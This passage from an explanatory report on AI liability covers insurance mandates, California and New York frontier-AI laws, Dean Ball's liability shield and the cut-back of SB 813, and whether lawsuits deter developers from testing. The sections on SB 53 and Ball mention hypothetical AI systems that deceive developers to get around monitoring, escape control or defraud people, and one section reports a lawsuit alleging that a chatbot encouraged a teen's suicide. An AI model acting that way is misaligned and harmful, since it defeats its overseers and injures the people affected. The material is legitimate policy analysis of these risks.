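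Trout admitted in a footnote that governments are judgment-proof against extinction too, meaning they couldn't pay for the damage either. The fee in his plan could still discourage a dangerous training run, because the developer pays it in advance. For that risk the fee is really a tax. But the government's inability to pay removes one reason to trust the price. A government that charges too little for flood insurance loses money when it has to pay for a flood, but it would never have to pay a claim for extinction.

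He did not intend the plan to replace regulation completely. He hoped it would produce better risk estimates and safety methods, which would make good rules easier to write. He wanted it to expire or shrink as companies became able to carry more of the risk themselves. A companion paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024), relied more on compulsory insurance. It proposed making developers strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that caused or easily could have caused catastrophic losses.

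### What makes frontier developers careless

In 2024 Trout thought the main problem was that developers could not pay for a catastrophe. By December 2025 he had changed his mind. He asked which companies could survive a $20 billion judgment, about the most that insurers could cover. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could and that many start-ups could not, but he was unsure about OpenAI. He wrote that the result surprised him.

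The largest start-ups have since become far more valuable. Investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion in early 2025. It was later preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, according to press reports cited in *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an autumn 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams. This growth supports Trout's conclusion for a $20 billion loss. It supports it less for a $1 trillion loss, because a company's shares would be worth much less after its model had caused a loss that large.

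Trout considered other reasons for carelessness more important, including competition for customers. A company will sell more subscriptions if it stops its chatbot from inventing facts, but it gains no obvious advantage over its rivals by making an AI takeover attempt less likely. Trout's evidence that companies neglect the second kind of work includes reports of rushed safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband the team working on control of superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. The survey measured researchers' preferences rather than company spending, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

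Safety research also helps competitors. Suppose a new method costs $50 million to develop and would reduce expected losses by $30 million at each of five companies. No single company would pay for it, but an insurer covering all five would, because the total saving is $150 million. An accident like Three Mile Island at one company could also turn the public against the others. And the founders of young companies tend to be overconfident about disasters they have never seen.

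Trout argues that ability to pay matters less than these pressures. He asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if the law made their companies keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents, and guesses that they would not. If he is right, a $200 million premium probably would not change their behaviour either. Anthropic had reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, so it could treat such a premium as a minor expense. An insurer would have to influence companies mostly through its conditions and its right to refuse cover, the parts of insurance that most resemble a licence.

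### Designing the requirement

Trout describes one insurance mandate that he expects to achieve little and another that he recommends:

| | Mandate likely to achieve little | Mandate Trout recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and companies that use their models | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, mostly small, with exclusions allowed | Named catastrophes, including attacks with biological weapons and failures of critical infrastructure |
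| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion |
| Permitted insurers | Almost any, including the developer's own | Only highly rated insurers, and none that insures just its parent company |

Trout's ban on captives, in the last row, conflicts with Weil's exemption for self-insurance. A captive is a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Large companies often own one, and Trout expects Google and Microsoft to use theirs if the law allows it. A captive cannot give an independent opinion of the risk. Weil wanted insurance partly to bring in a more cautious decision-maker, and Trout's ban serves that purpose better than Weil's exemption does.

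Trout's conversations with insurers led him to expect that a few would sell several hundred million dollars of catastrophic cover, for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit, but that none would sell much more than $500 million. The $2 billion mandate would therefore need a new insurer. He would first encourage the developers to form a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its policyholders. If they didn't, the government could make existing insurers share the risk in a joint underwriting association. He called a complete halt to AI development for lack of insurance "a pyrrhic victory", though someone who wants a pause might consider it the best result the law could produce.

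A mutual would start with little money. If five developers each paid a 10% premium for $2 billion of cover, it would collect $1 billion in its first year, half the cost of one full claim. It would therefore need reserves from its members or cover from other insurers. Its members might also prefer low standards. In negligence cases, courts often compare a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry has a reason to discourage improvements that would make its other customers look careless. Trout's answer is strict liability, under which that comparison does not matter.

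Even a well-run insurer cares about losses only up to the policy limit. Suppose one model has a 0.1% chance of causing $2 billion of harm and another has the same chance of causing $2 trillion. With a $2 billion limit, the expected claim is $2 million for both, so the insurer has no financial reason to treat the second model as more dangerous. Trout hopes that precautions against the smaller catastrophe will also help prevent the larger one. Hanson and Weil rely on a similar assumption.

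### What cyber insurers changed

Daniel Schwarcz, who teaches insurance law at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff, who teaches cybersecurity policy at Tufts University's Fletcher School, doubt that insurers could control AI developers. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), they base their case on cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches. They recall that the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together in October 2012 to help the cyber insurance market grow. People in government and business expected insurers to learn from claims which defences worked and to give discounts to companies that used them.

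The market grew, but the discounts mostly did not follow. Insurers relied on long questionnaires that asked, for instance, whether a company used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A company could truthfully answer yes while leaving old accounts unprotected. Because insurers could not easily check a company's security, most set premiums by revenue and industry. A company that spent heavily on security paid about as much as a careless company of the same size.

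Insurers also lacked data, since victims did not have to report most attacks, and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers. They doubled or tripled many customers' premiums, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). Many insurers excluded the largest risks, such as attacks by foreign states.

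After a cyberattack, insurers often supplied lawyers to oversee the investigation. Some lawyers did not want anyone to record which defences had failed, because victims might use the record in court. This might reduce the company's legal costs, but the company and its insurer did not learn how to prevent the next attack.

Insurers did change some behaviour. Many now require encryption, firewalls and multi-factor authentication, though Schwarcz and Wolff say insurers often lack good evidence about which of these helps most. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard.

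In Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, he replied that cyber insurers had begun to scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly form. He also argued that AI insurers need not wait for accidents to get data, because they can cheaply test a live model by attacking it. (Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, which did not fund his research.)

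His best example is nuclear power. In the 1970s, with very few accidents to study, insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation. That turned out to be roughly right, while a government report had estimated one per 20,000 years. This is good evidence that insurers can price a rare danger when they cover it knowingly. But reactor designs were fairly stable, while a frontier model may be obsolete within a year.

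Trout also argued that insurers must be pricing total cyber risk fairly well, because cyber insurance is profitable overall. In 2017, the year of the large NotPetya and WannaCry attacks, insurers paid out only about 32 cents per dollar of premium. Exclusions partly explain that low payout. NotPetya caused about $10 billion in losses worldwide, and insurers covered about $3 billion. Cyber insurance is therefore weak evidence that insurers could manage catastrophic AI risk, since it stays profitable partly by refusing to cover catastrophes.

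Crude premiums that rise with the scale of deployment can still do some good, because they give a developer a reason to deploy less even if the insurer cannot tell whether the developer is careful. But Schwarcz and Wolff are right that such premiums do not reward safety work. To reward it, insurers would have to know which precautions deserve a discount or should be conditions of cover. Multi-factor authentication was a known defence that companies had been slow to adopt, but nobody has an equivalent for very capable AI systems. Anthropic also made this point when it objected to detailed state rules.

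Schwarcz and Wolff concluded that governments should require incident reports, audits and tests early on. They admitted that regulators would face many of the same difficulties as insurers. A regulator can at least make every company report its failures, while an insurer that asks too many questions may lose customers to one that asks fewer. Trout agreed that reporting was valuable and wanted insurers to use the results.

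### How safety advocates answered

In October 2023, Yoshua Bengio and other prominent researchers asked governments to make companies legally liable for harms that "can be reasonably foreseen and prevented", according to Insurance Journal (2023). Bengio later supported SB 1047. Research Money's *AI development is like speeding in a car on a twisty mountain* reported that, after Newsom vetoed the bill, Bengio named transparency and liability as the two major things governments could use to slow the race. Such liability would not by itself require a developer to buy insurance, and a company that thought its model was safe could choose not to.

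Some of the strongest support for insurance comes from people with ties to both safety organisations and the insurance business. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist argued that insurers could improve AI safety as they had improved fire safety in Philadelphia, by rewarding safer buildings. Rajiv Dattani sits on the board of the model evaluator METR, and Rune Kvist sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety. Dattani and Kvist co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so they would profit from the policy they recommend, which is a reason to check their evidence but doesn't refute their argument.

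The article in Common Dreams took the opposite view and called for licensing and independent testing, along with liability and financial backstops, because nobody could pay for an existential catastrophe afterwards. That objection is weaker when insurance is a condition of release, because an insurer can refuse cover before anyone is hurt. But the refusal would protect the public only as well as the insurer understood the model.

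The law professor Mark Geistfeld objected, in an abstract published by LexBlog, that liability insurance often pays for injuries that victims' own health insurance already covers. Broad strict liability would increase this duplication, and customers would pay for it through higher prices. His objection is stronger for everyday injuries than for catastrophes, so it favours Trout's narrow mandate over one that covers every AI accident.

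### The market in 2026

Developers can buy some cover. Policies for technology errors may pay if an AI agent makes a bad transaction, and general liability policies may pay if a product containing AI injures someone. Insurers wrote most of these policies without AI in mind. As of late 2025, insurance brokers generally expected the policies to cover the kinds of losses AI had caused so far, partly because courts tend to read an ambiguous policy in the customer's favour.

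Catastrophes are different. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. They also limit what the insurer pays for any one event. His figures for usual premiums, applied to $100 million of cover, show how insurers regard the risk:

| Type of cover | Yearly premium for $100 million |
|---|---|
| Cyber | $50,000 to $500,000 |
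| Technology errors | $300,000 to $3 million |
| Catastrophic AI accidents (Trout's estimate) | $6 million to $10 million |

In January 2026 Trout wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough insurance even for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they already faced. Specialist insurers and start-ups such as Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch were competing to sell dedicated AI policies, largely to reassure businesses that wanted to use AI products.

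Meanwhile, general insurers were withdrawing cover for AI damages. In April 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude these damages from corporate policies, according to the Washington think tank CSIS in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). The figure counts requests, so it does not show what share of businesses had lost cover. CSIS described insurance as the most important de facto regulator of AI deployment in the United States, but said it was "regulating by withdrawal".

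Insurers' withdrawal from AI coverage is a poor way to control frontier developers. A hospital or bank that cannot insure an AI system may decide not to use it, whatever its quality. The developer loses some sales but can legally carry on without insurance, and no insurer inspects its work. Compulsory insurance would change that, but if a legislature required developers to carry $2 billion of catastrophic cover now, probably nobody would sell it to them. Under Trout's rules, they would have to wait for a mutual or a joint underwriting association, while Weil's would let a company that could set aside $2 billion go ahead on its own judgment.

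## What the laws and bills after SB 1047's veto kept of liability

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, another of Scott Wiener's bills on the most powerful AI models, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety plan, but it leaves out SB 1047's duty of reasonable care and gives injured people no new way to sue. New York adopted nearly the same law within months. California legislators were also considering a bill to protect certified developers from lawsuits, but they removed that protection before passing it in 2026. These laws therefore left ordinary tort law almost unchanged.

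### Published plans in California and New York

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold as SB 1047, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they handle catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the harm would come from the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping human control.

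The framework must cover topics such as how the company tests for dangerous abilities, protects its models from theft and manages the risks of using them internally, but the company decides what to promise. For example, it must describe its approach to testing by outsiders but does not have to hire outside testers. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model, report serious incidents to the state, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

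Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that breaks these rules owes up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Employees who report dangers can sue to enforce their protection from retaliation, but they can win only court orders and legal fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025).

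New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment brought it close to SB 53. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

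The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive reports. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with this office. The act lists only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts as required contents, not evidence that its models are safe, so the requirement is less like a licence than it sounds.

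| | SB 1047 as passed (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act as amended (New York, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main safety duty | Take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None required | None required |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
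| Harm needed for that penalty | Harm or an imminent threat | No | No |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| New right for victims to sue | None, though the attorney general could seek damages | None | None |

For a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train, the first fine under SB 1047 could have reached $100 million. Under SB 53, a fine can reach $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. But the attorney general can seek this fine as soon as a company fails to publish its framework or breaks it. Both states therefore kept some weak enforcement before harm occurs and gave up most of SB 1047's penalties after harm.

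The fines are probably too small to change an expensive decision. In the earlier example, a precaution cost the developer $25 million and saved it only $20 million, but a guaranteed $10 million fine for skipping it made it worthwhile. With a $1 million fine, taking the precaution would still cost the developer $4 million more than skipping it. The developer would also owe the fine only if its framework had promised the precaution, so it could avoid the fine by promising less.

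Illinois went further on audits. Its legislature passed SB 315 in 2026, and by July Governor Pritzker had signalled he would sign it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The bill largely copies SB 53 but requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a summary of the findings. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary and must describe any material departure from the bill's requirements. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the full report. The audits make it harder for a company to break its own promises unnoticed. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

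### What a victim can do with a published plan

Suppose again that criminals use a model to do $600 million of damage to a group of hospitals, and that the developer skipped a test it had promised to run. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a penalty for the broken promise, but the penalty does not compensate the hospitals, which still have to sue for ordinary negligence. They can quote the developer's published framework in that suit, as they could have quoted its safety protocol under SB 1047, but they will find little to quote if the developer made few promises.

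SB 1047 would have done more to help victims answer the argument that only the criminals were to blame, because it imposed a duty not to produce models that "materially" enabled such an attack. Neither later law imposes an equivalent duty. New York's act expressly lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. It neither creates nor removes any private right to sue.

Both legislatures declared that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. A plaintiff's lawyer might cite this declaration. It does not create a duty, but a judge deciding whether developers owe any care to strangers might give it some weight. The developer would answer that California's legislature knew how to impose such a duty, since it had passed one in SB 1047, and did not do so in SB 53.

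The new laws also give courts and the public little information about near misses, for which Hanson and Weil wanted large damages. SB 1047 would have required a report whenever an incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. No death or injury is required when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

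An AI agent that escaped and stole $10 million without hurting anyone would therefore probably go unreported unless it had also deceived its developer. When a company reports an incident, both states exempt the report from public-records requests. The public database that Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2023 would have given victims much more information.

California's legislature was more willing to let people sue over a harm that was already familiar. SB 243, on companion chatbots, requires operators to have a procedure for users who talk of suicide or self-harm. In April 2025, the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in *SB 813 (McNerney)* that SB 243 would give a bereaved family a claim of its own. SB 243 became law later that year, without an earlier requirement for yearly outside audits. A lawsuit is a practical remedy for such a family because they can identify the chatbot,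 the conversation and the child, whereas the victims of a future catastrophe do not yet exist as a group that could ask for one.

### Why safety groups accepted disclosure

Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047, so they knew that a bill with a duty of care and large fines could pass the legislature and still be vetoed. Anthropic and a coalition of safety, labour and civil-society groups supported SB 53.

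The findings at the start of SB 53 justify disclosure without relying on the veto. Leading developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported enough or did so consistently. Officials need prompt news of serious incidents to respond to them. Smaller companies' models may also become dangerous later, according to the findings, and the state may then need further laws. On this view, disclosure produces the evidence for later rules. Disclosure also avoids Anthropic's main objection to SB 1047, that nobody knew what an adequate safety plan was, because the state does not have to judge the plan.

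Anthropic's July 2024 letter proposed requiring companies to publish a plan and follow it, and holding them liable if a defective plan contributed to a catastrophe. SB 53 resembles the first half of that proposal but omits the second. A company that writes a weak plan therefore faces only public criticism and whatever liability it already had under negligence law.

Safety groups did not regard the bargain as final. An earlier version of SB 53 required yearly outside audits. Encode, which sponsored SB 53 as a disclosure law, also endorsed a federal liability bill, the AI LEAD Act, the year SB 53 passed.

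By June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought disclosure was no longer enough. In an essay that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted, he wrote that once-abstract risks were "clearly here". He wanted qualified third parties to test powerful models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He also wanted the government to block or reverse the release of any model that fell short of high standards, as aviation regulators can with an aeroplane.

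This is close to licensing, and it is a large change from 2024, when Amodei's company, Anthropic, asked California to give up most of its power to act before harm occurred. Anthropic acknowledged even then that detailed rules might make sense within a few years. But when Amodei decided that the danger had become more serious, he moved towards regulation that applies before harm occurs rather than the stronger liability that Anthropic had first offered as the alternative.

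### Dean Ball's exchange of audits for protection

Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, proposed nearly the reverse of a liability-first policy. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he suggested using protection from lawsuits as a reward for safety work. The plan works as follows:

1. A government commission licenses private bodies that write safety standards and are independent of the industry.
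2. AI developers may volunteer for certification by one of these bodies, which audits them every year.
3. A certified developer is protected from tort suits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
4. The commission periodically audits the private bodies and renews their licences.
5. The protection does not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
6. A private body can withdraw the protection from a developer that breaks its standards.
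7. The commission can revoke the licence of a body that neglects its work.

Ball thought tort law was reasonably well suited to most harm from AI products, and that OpenAI could and probably should be liable if one of its models escaped during testing and defrauded people. The shield would cover only misuse by others, so it would keep much of the liability that Weil cared about most, for systems that pursue forbidden goals by themselves, but remove most of the liability that SB 1047 was meant to strengthen.

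Ball's main argument was that AI will become a platform that the rest of the economy runs on, like electricity or the telephone network. Nobody sues the telephone company over a fraud committed by telephone, although a power company can be liable if a badly maintained line starts a fire. Ball imagined a world where humans have no intelligence until someone finds a spring whose water provides it and sells the water to everyone else. If the seller had to pay for all the harm that intelligent people later did, nobody would stay in the business.

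Negligence law is less strict than that, since a developer that took reasonable care would owe nothing. Ball worried that a jury could call almost any harm foreseeable when the product is intelligence itself. This is a serious objection to strict liability for misuse, but a weaker one to SB 1047, which confined its duty to a few kinds of catastrophe. The telephone comparison is also flawed because a developer can train its model to refuse a dangerous request. Anthropic had admitted the same flaw in the laptop comparison.

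Ball's practical objections are harder to dismiss. Victims tend to sue the richest company involved, even if another was more at fault. His example was Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built partly on an Anthropic model. If Manus had injured someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue. A developer that publishes its model's weights can never control misuse as well as one that keeps them private, so a court might find every open developer negligent. Most cases settle, which gives other companies no guidance. Ball also feared that one bad ruling could set the American industry back by months in its competition with China.

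He also cited estimates that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with 85% under the federal compensation programme for vaccine injuries. But that programme pays people who would otherwise have sued, and Ball's seven steps include no such fund. The victims of a certified developer that was merely careless would therefore get nothing under his proposal.

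The shield's value depends on the liability it removes. Suppose a developer expects a 1% chance each year of losing a $600 million negligence suit over misuse, and certification costs $2 million a year.

- Its expected loss is $6 million, so it pays for certification.
- If courts usually blame only the criminal, the chance might be 0.1% and the expected loss $600,000. The developer then stays out.

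Ball's plan therefore attracts developers only if tort law already threatens them. His own account suggests that it does. But van der Merwe and colleagues, who were also wary of liability shields, had warned that victims of misuse might struggle to prove causation.

Ball expected several private bodies to compete, which would keep costs down and let each specialise, for instance in open-weight models. To stop developers from choosing the most lenient body, he relied on the seventh step. If a body lost its licence, every company it had certified would lose protection at once. That threat is perhaps too strong to use, since a commission might hesitate to expose several leading developers to lawsuits because their certifier had overlooked one company's violations.

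### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

In March 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney put a version of this plan before California's legislature as SB 813. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill and hoped to become one of the certifying bodies.

The bill's shield was much broader than Ball's. Certification would have been a complete defence to any claim for personal injury or property damage caused by the AI model or application, not only to claims over misuse. It would have protected companies that used the system as well as those that built it. The only exception was for intentional misconduct, so even a reckless company could have escaped liability.

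The California Senate Judiciary Committee called this "near total immunity". It gave the example of a company that puts certified self-driving software in its cars, notices serious safety problems, and sends the cars onto public streets anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family couldn't sue the company or the software's developer. The company would also have a reason not to investigate, because its findings might be used to show that it caused the harm intentionally.

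The committee also expected certifying bodies to lower their standards to attract customers, and doubted that the attorney general, who was to oversee them, could monitor them closely. Unlike SB 1047, which had set a minimum for developers, SB 813 would in effect set a maximum, the committee argued, because a developer would have no legal reason to do more than keep its certificate.

McNerney agreed to weaken the shield, and by May 2025 it was only a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A court would assume that the developer had been careful until it found admissible evidence to the contrary. This would have helped developers little, because the victim in an ordinary negligence suit has to produce such evidence anyway. It would have helped them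 more under the rule Abungu preferred, which makes developers prove that they were not at fault.

In January 2026 the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) left the presumption out of its description of the bill, although an older estimate of court costs in the same document still mentioned it. In July an Assembly committee added a clause on how an audit would count in court. Newsom signed the bill on 9 September, and the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no liability shield. Under that text, when someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system went through an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

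For the pedestrian's family, the successive versions would have worked like this:

| Version of SB 813 | Effect of certification or an audit on the family's suit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | The family loses against both companies unless it proves intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | The court presumes that the developer was careful until the family produces contrary evidence; the company running the cars gets no presumption |
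| September 2026, as enacted | The court considers the audit along with the other evidence |

The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, had asked for almost exactly this when they opposed the first version. They argued that courts could already consider whether a company had met a good outside standard, and that victims should not lose their rights when the standard was bad. Under the enacted clause, the developer in the example can point to its audit, and the family can reply that the auditor never tested the software at night.

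The act also does not make anyone liable solely for failing to meet a standard, and it leaves audits voluntary. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write requirements for "independent verification organizations", which will assess AI systems, but no developer has to hire one. Senator Jerry McNerney's office called the act the first such AI safety law in the nation. On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported.

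### Whether a shield was a fair price for audits

In 2025 some academics and civil-society experts supported the original SB 813, writing that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies and that independent experts could write strong standards while remaining accountable to government. This was a good argument for outside standards, but not for taking rights away from victims. The law that passed includes the independent experts but not the immunity.

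Three civil-society groups, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity, argued against the shield. Under it, they said, the developer of a certified armed drone that accidentally brought down a passenger aircraft would owe nothing, even if it had recklessly rushed the design and even if the certifying body had already begun to withdraw the certificate. The groups preferred that legislators simply require companies to accept regulation, as they do for other dangerous products.

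Defenders of a shield answered that a state may be unable to pass a compulsory rule. California had failed to enact mandatory audits in SB 1047 and had dropped them from SB 53. A voluntary scheme with a strong reward might have persuaded some developers to open their records to outsiders, when the realistic alternative was no audit. But victims would have borne the losses from every careless mistake the auditors missed, and the auditors would have been working in a field with few settled standards.

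After the shield was removed, organisations concerned with AI safety moved towards supporting the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI supported it in 2026 because nobody had yet defined who was qualified to test advanced AI, and because experts could update standards that would soon become obsolete if written into statute. Encode and the Secure AI Project said they would support the bill if legislators amended it. Encode's quoted request was about who would appoint the members of a proposed standards commission. The final version replaced that commission with the existing state agency.

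Industry groups still objected. TechNet, which represents technology companies, complained in January that the bill lacked "clear incentives". The software industry group BSA argued in August that rules for auditors were premature, since California did not generally require private companies to have their AI audited. They had identified a real weakness, because without a liability shield or an audit requirement, a developer has only modest reasons to pay for an audit, such as gaining customers' trust and somewhat improving its position in court.

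Legislators elsewhere turned to compulsory audits, which remove the need to offer developers protection from lawsuits as an inducement to accept an auditor. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It also uses independent verification organisations, but a federal centre would license them and large developers would have to retain one. The verifier would assess twice a year whether the company was complying and whether its safety framework was adequate, and the centre could refer problems to the attorney general.

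## Whether liability discourages developers from looking for danger, and what the 2026 incidents show

The laws that California and New York passed after SB 1047's veto rely on developers to find and report dangers in their own systems. Ketan Ramakrishnan, the Yale law professor who co-wrote the 2024 Lawfare article on tort law, thinks the threat of lawsuits can make developers less willing to do either. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan calls liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse".

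Most of Ketan Ramakrishnan's article defends negligence as the best basis for suing AI developers. But he thinks liability has two side effects that no choice of standard can remove. Developers may avoid learning about the harm they cause, and a developer facing ruin may take larger risks. His view could influence judges because he is the associate reporter for the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, according to his Berkman Klein Center profile.

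### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Companies have commercial reasons not to study the dangers of their products too closely, since bad results can damage their reputation, and lawsuits add a legal reason. A company can cite thorough testing as proof of reasonable care, but victims can use the test records to show that the product caused their injuries. The records may also show that the company knew about the danger, which could expose it to punitive damages.

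Suppose a developer sees a 10% chance that a flaw in its chatbot has already caused $400 million of harm and will cause another $200 million unless someone fixes it. A $2 million study would show whether it has, and the fix would cost almost nothing.

- Without the study, victims can prove the cause only one time in four. The developer expects to pay 10% × 25% × $600 million, or $15 million.
- With the study, the developer prevents the second harm, but victims of the first can prove their case nine times in ten. It expects to pay 10% × 90% × $400 million, or $36 million, plus $2 million for the study.

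The study would prevent an expected $20 million of harm, but the developer would be $23 million better off without it. If the developer had done the study before release, there would have been no past victims, and the study would have saved it money. In this example, liability encourages testing before release and discourages it afterwards. Liability can also discourage testing before release if the developer expects to find a danger it can't remove, because the developer would then have to give up the product or sell it with proof of the danger on file.

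Ramakrishnan says the pattern is familiar from lawsuits over toxic substances. But regulators of chemicals, cars and consumer products can demand information or order recalls, which gives companies a reason to investigate anyway. He thinks the problem is worse for AI because there is little regulation and because developers employ many of the leading experts. Some of the most serious dangers, such as AI systems that escape human control or help people make biological weapons, are also among the least understood.

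In a 2025 piece for LawAI, Weil cited the companies' expertise as an argument for liability. He is right that a developer facing damages has a reason to use what it knows to prevent accidents, but it also has a reason to keep some of that knowledge out of court, and perhaps to avoid looking for dangers at all.

Cyber insurance offers some evidence that liability discourages companies from looking for danger. Schwarcz and Wolff found that lawyers often did not want anyone to record which defences had failed. The evidence from AI is more mixed. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one of its models could do so. It published both findings even though a victim's lawyer could someday quote them.

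Lawsuits also reveal some facts. After a teenager, Adam Raine, killed himself, his family sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged him and that the company had rushed the chatbot to market over the objections of safety researchers. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, so the possibility of such a suit was a reason to test. Ramakrishnan also cites research showing that private lawyers have helped start car recalls. But a lawsuit usually reveals such facts only after someone has been hurt, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe.

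### What changes under strict liability

Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would only partly solve the information problem. Victims would no longer need to prove what the developer knew, but proof that it ignored a known danger would still make punitive damages more likely and could lead juries to award more for pain and suffering. Evidence that the model caused the harm would become even more damaging to the developer, because victims would need little else to win.

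He gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If it keeps the model on its own servers, it can record how people use it. If it publishes the weights and criminals use a copy in a cyberattack, the victims may never be able to show which model the criminals used. Negligence and strict liability both give the developer a reason to choose the riskier release, because it leaves less evidence. But under negligence, the developer also risks a jury finding that choice careless, a deterrent that strict liability removes.

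Like Shavell, Ramakrishnan thinks negligence works better when the harm could bankrupt the developer. He imagines a developer worth $5 billion whose model could cause $200 billion of damage, and three safety regimes it could adopt. The table uses his figures and assumes that a court finds a developer negligent if and only if the developer does less than the court requires.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Under negligence, if the court requires the advanced regime | Under negligence, if the court requires the comprehensive regime |
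|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

The comprehensive regime is best for society, since its cost and the remaining expected harm total $400 million, compared with about $2 billion for the basic regime. Under strict liability, the developer adopts only the basic regime. Under a negligence rule, it adopts the advanced regime, but only if the court requires no more than that. If the court requires the comprehensive regime, the developer's cheapest choice is again to adopt the basic regime and risk bankruptcy.

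Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the two stricter regimes, depending on how well courts recognise the reduction in risk. But by his figures, the incentive is smaller than the cost of the strictest regime. The other, the advanced regime, is worthwhile only if the developer thinks it has a better than 60% chance of satisfying the court. Negligence does at least as well as strict liability in every column of his table, but under it a $5 billion company still has less reason to take care than one with $200 billion to lose.

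He adds that under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its executives that better tests and safeguards may save it from ruin, but that under strict liability they can't make this argument once the possible damages exceed everything the company owns.

### Gambling after an accident

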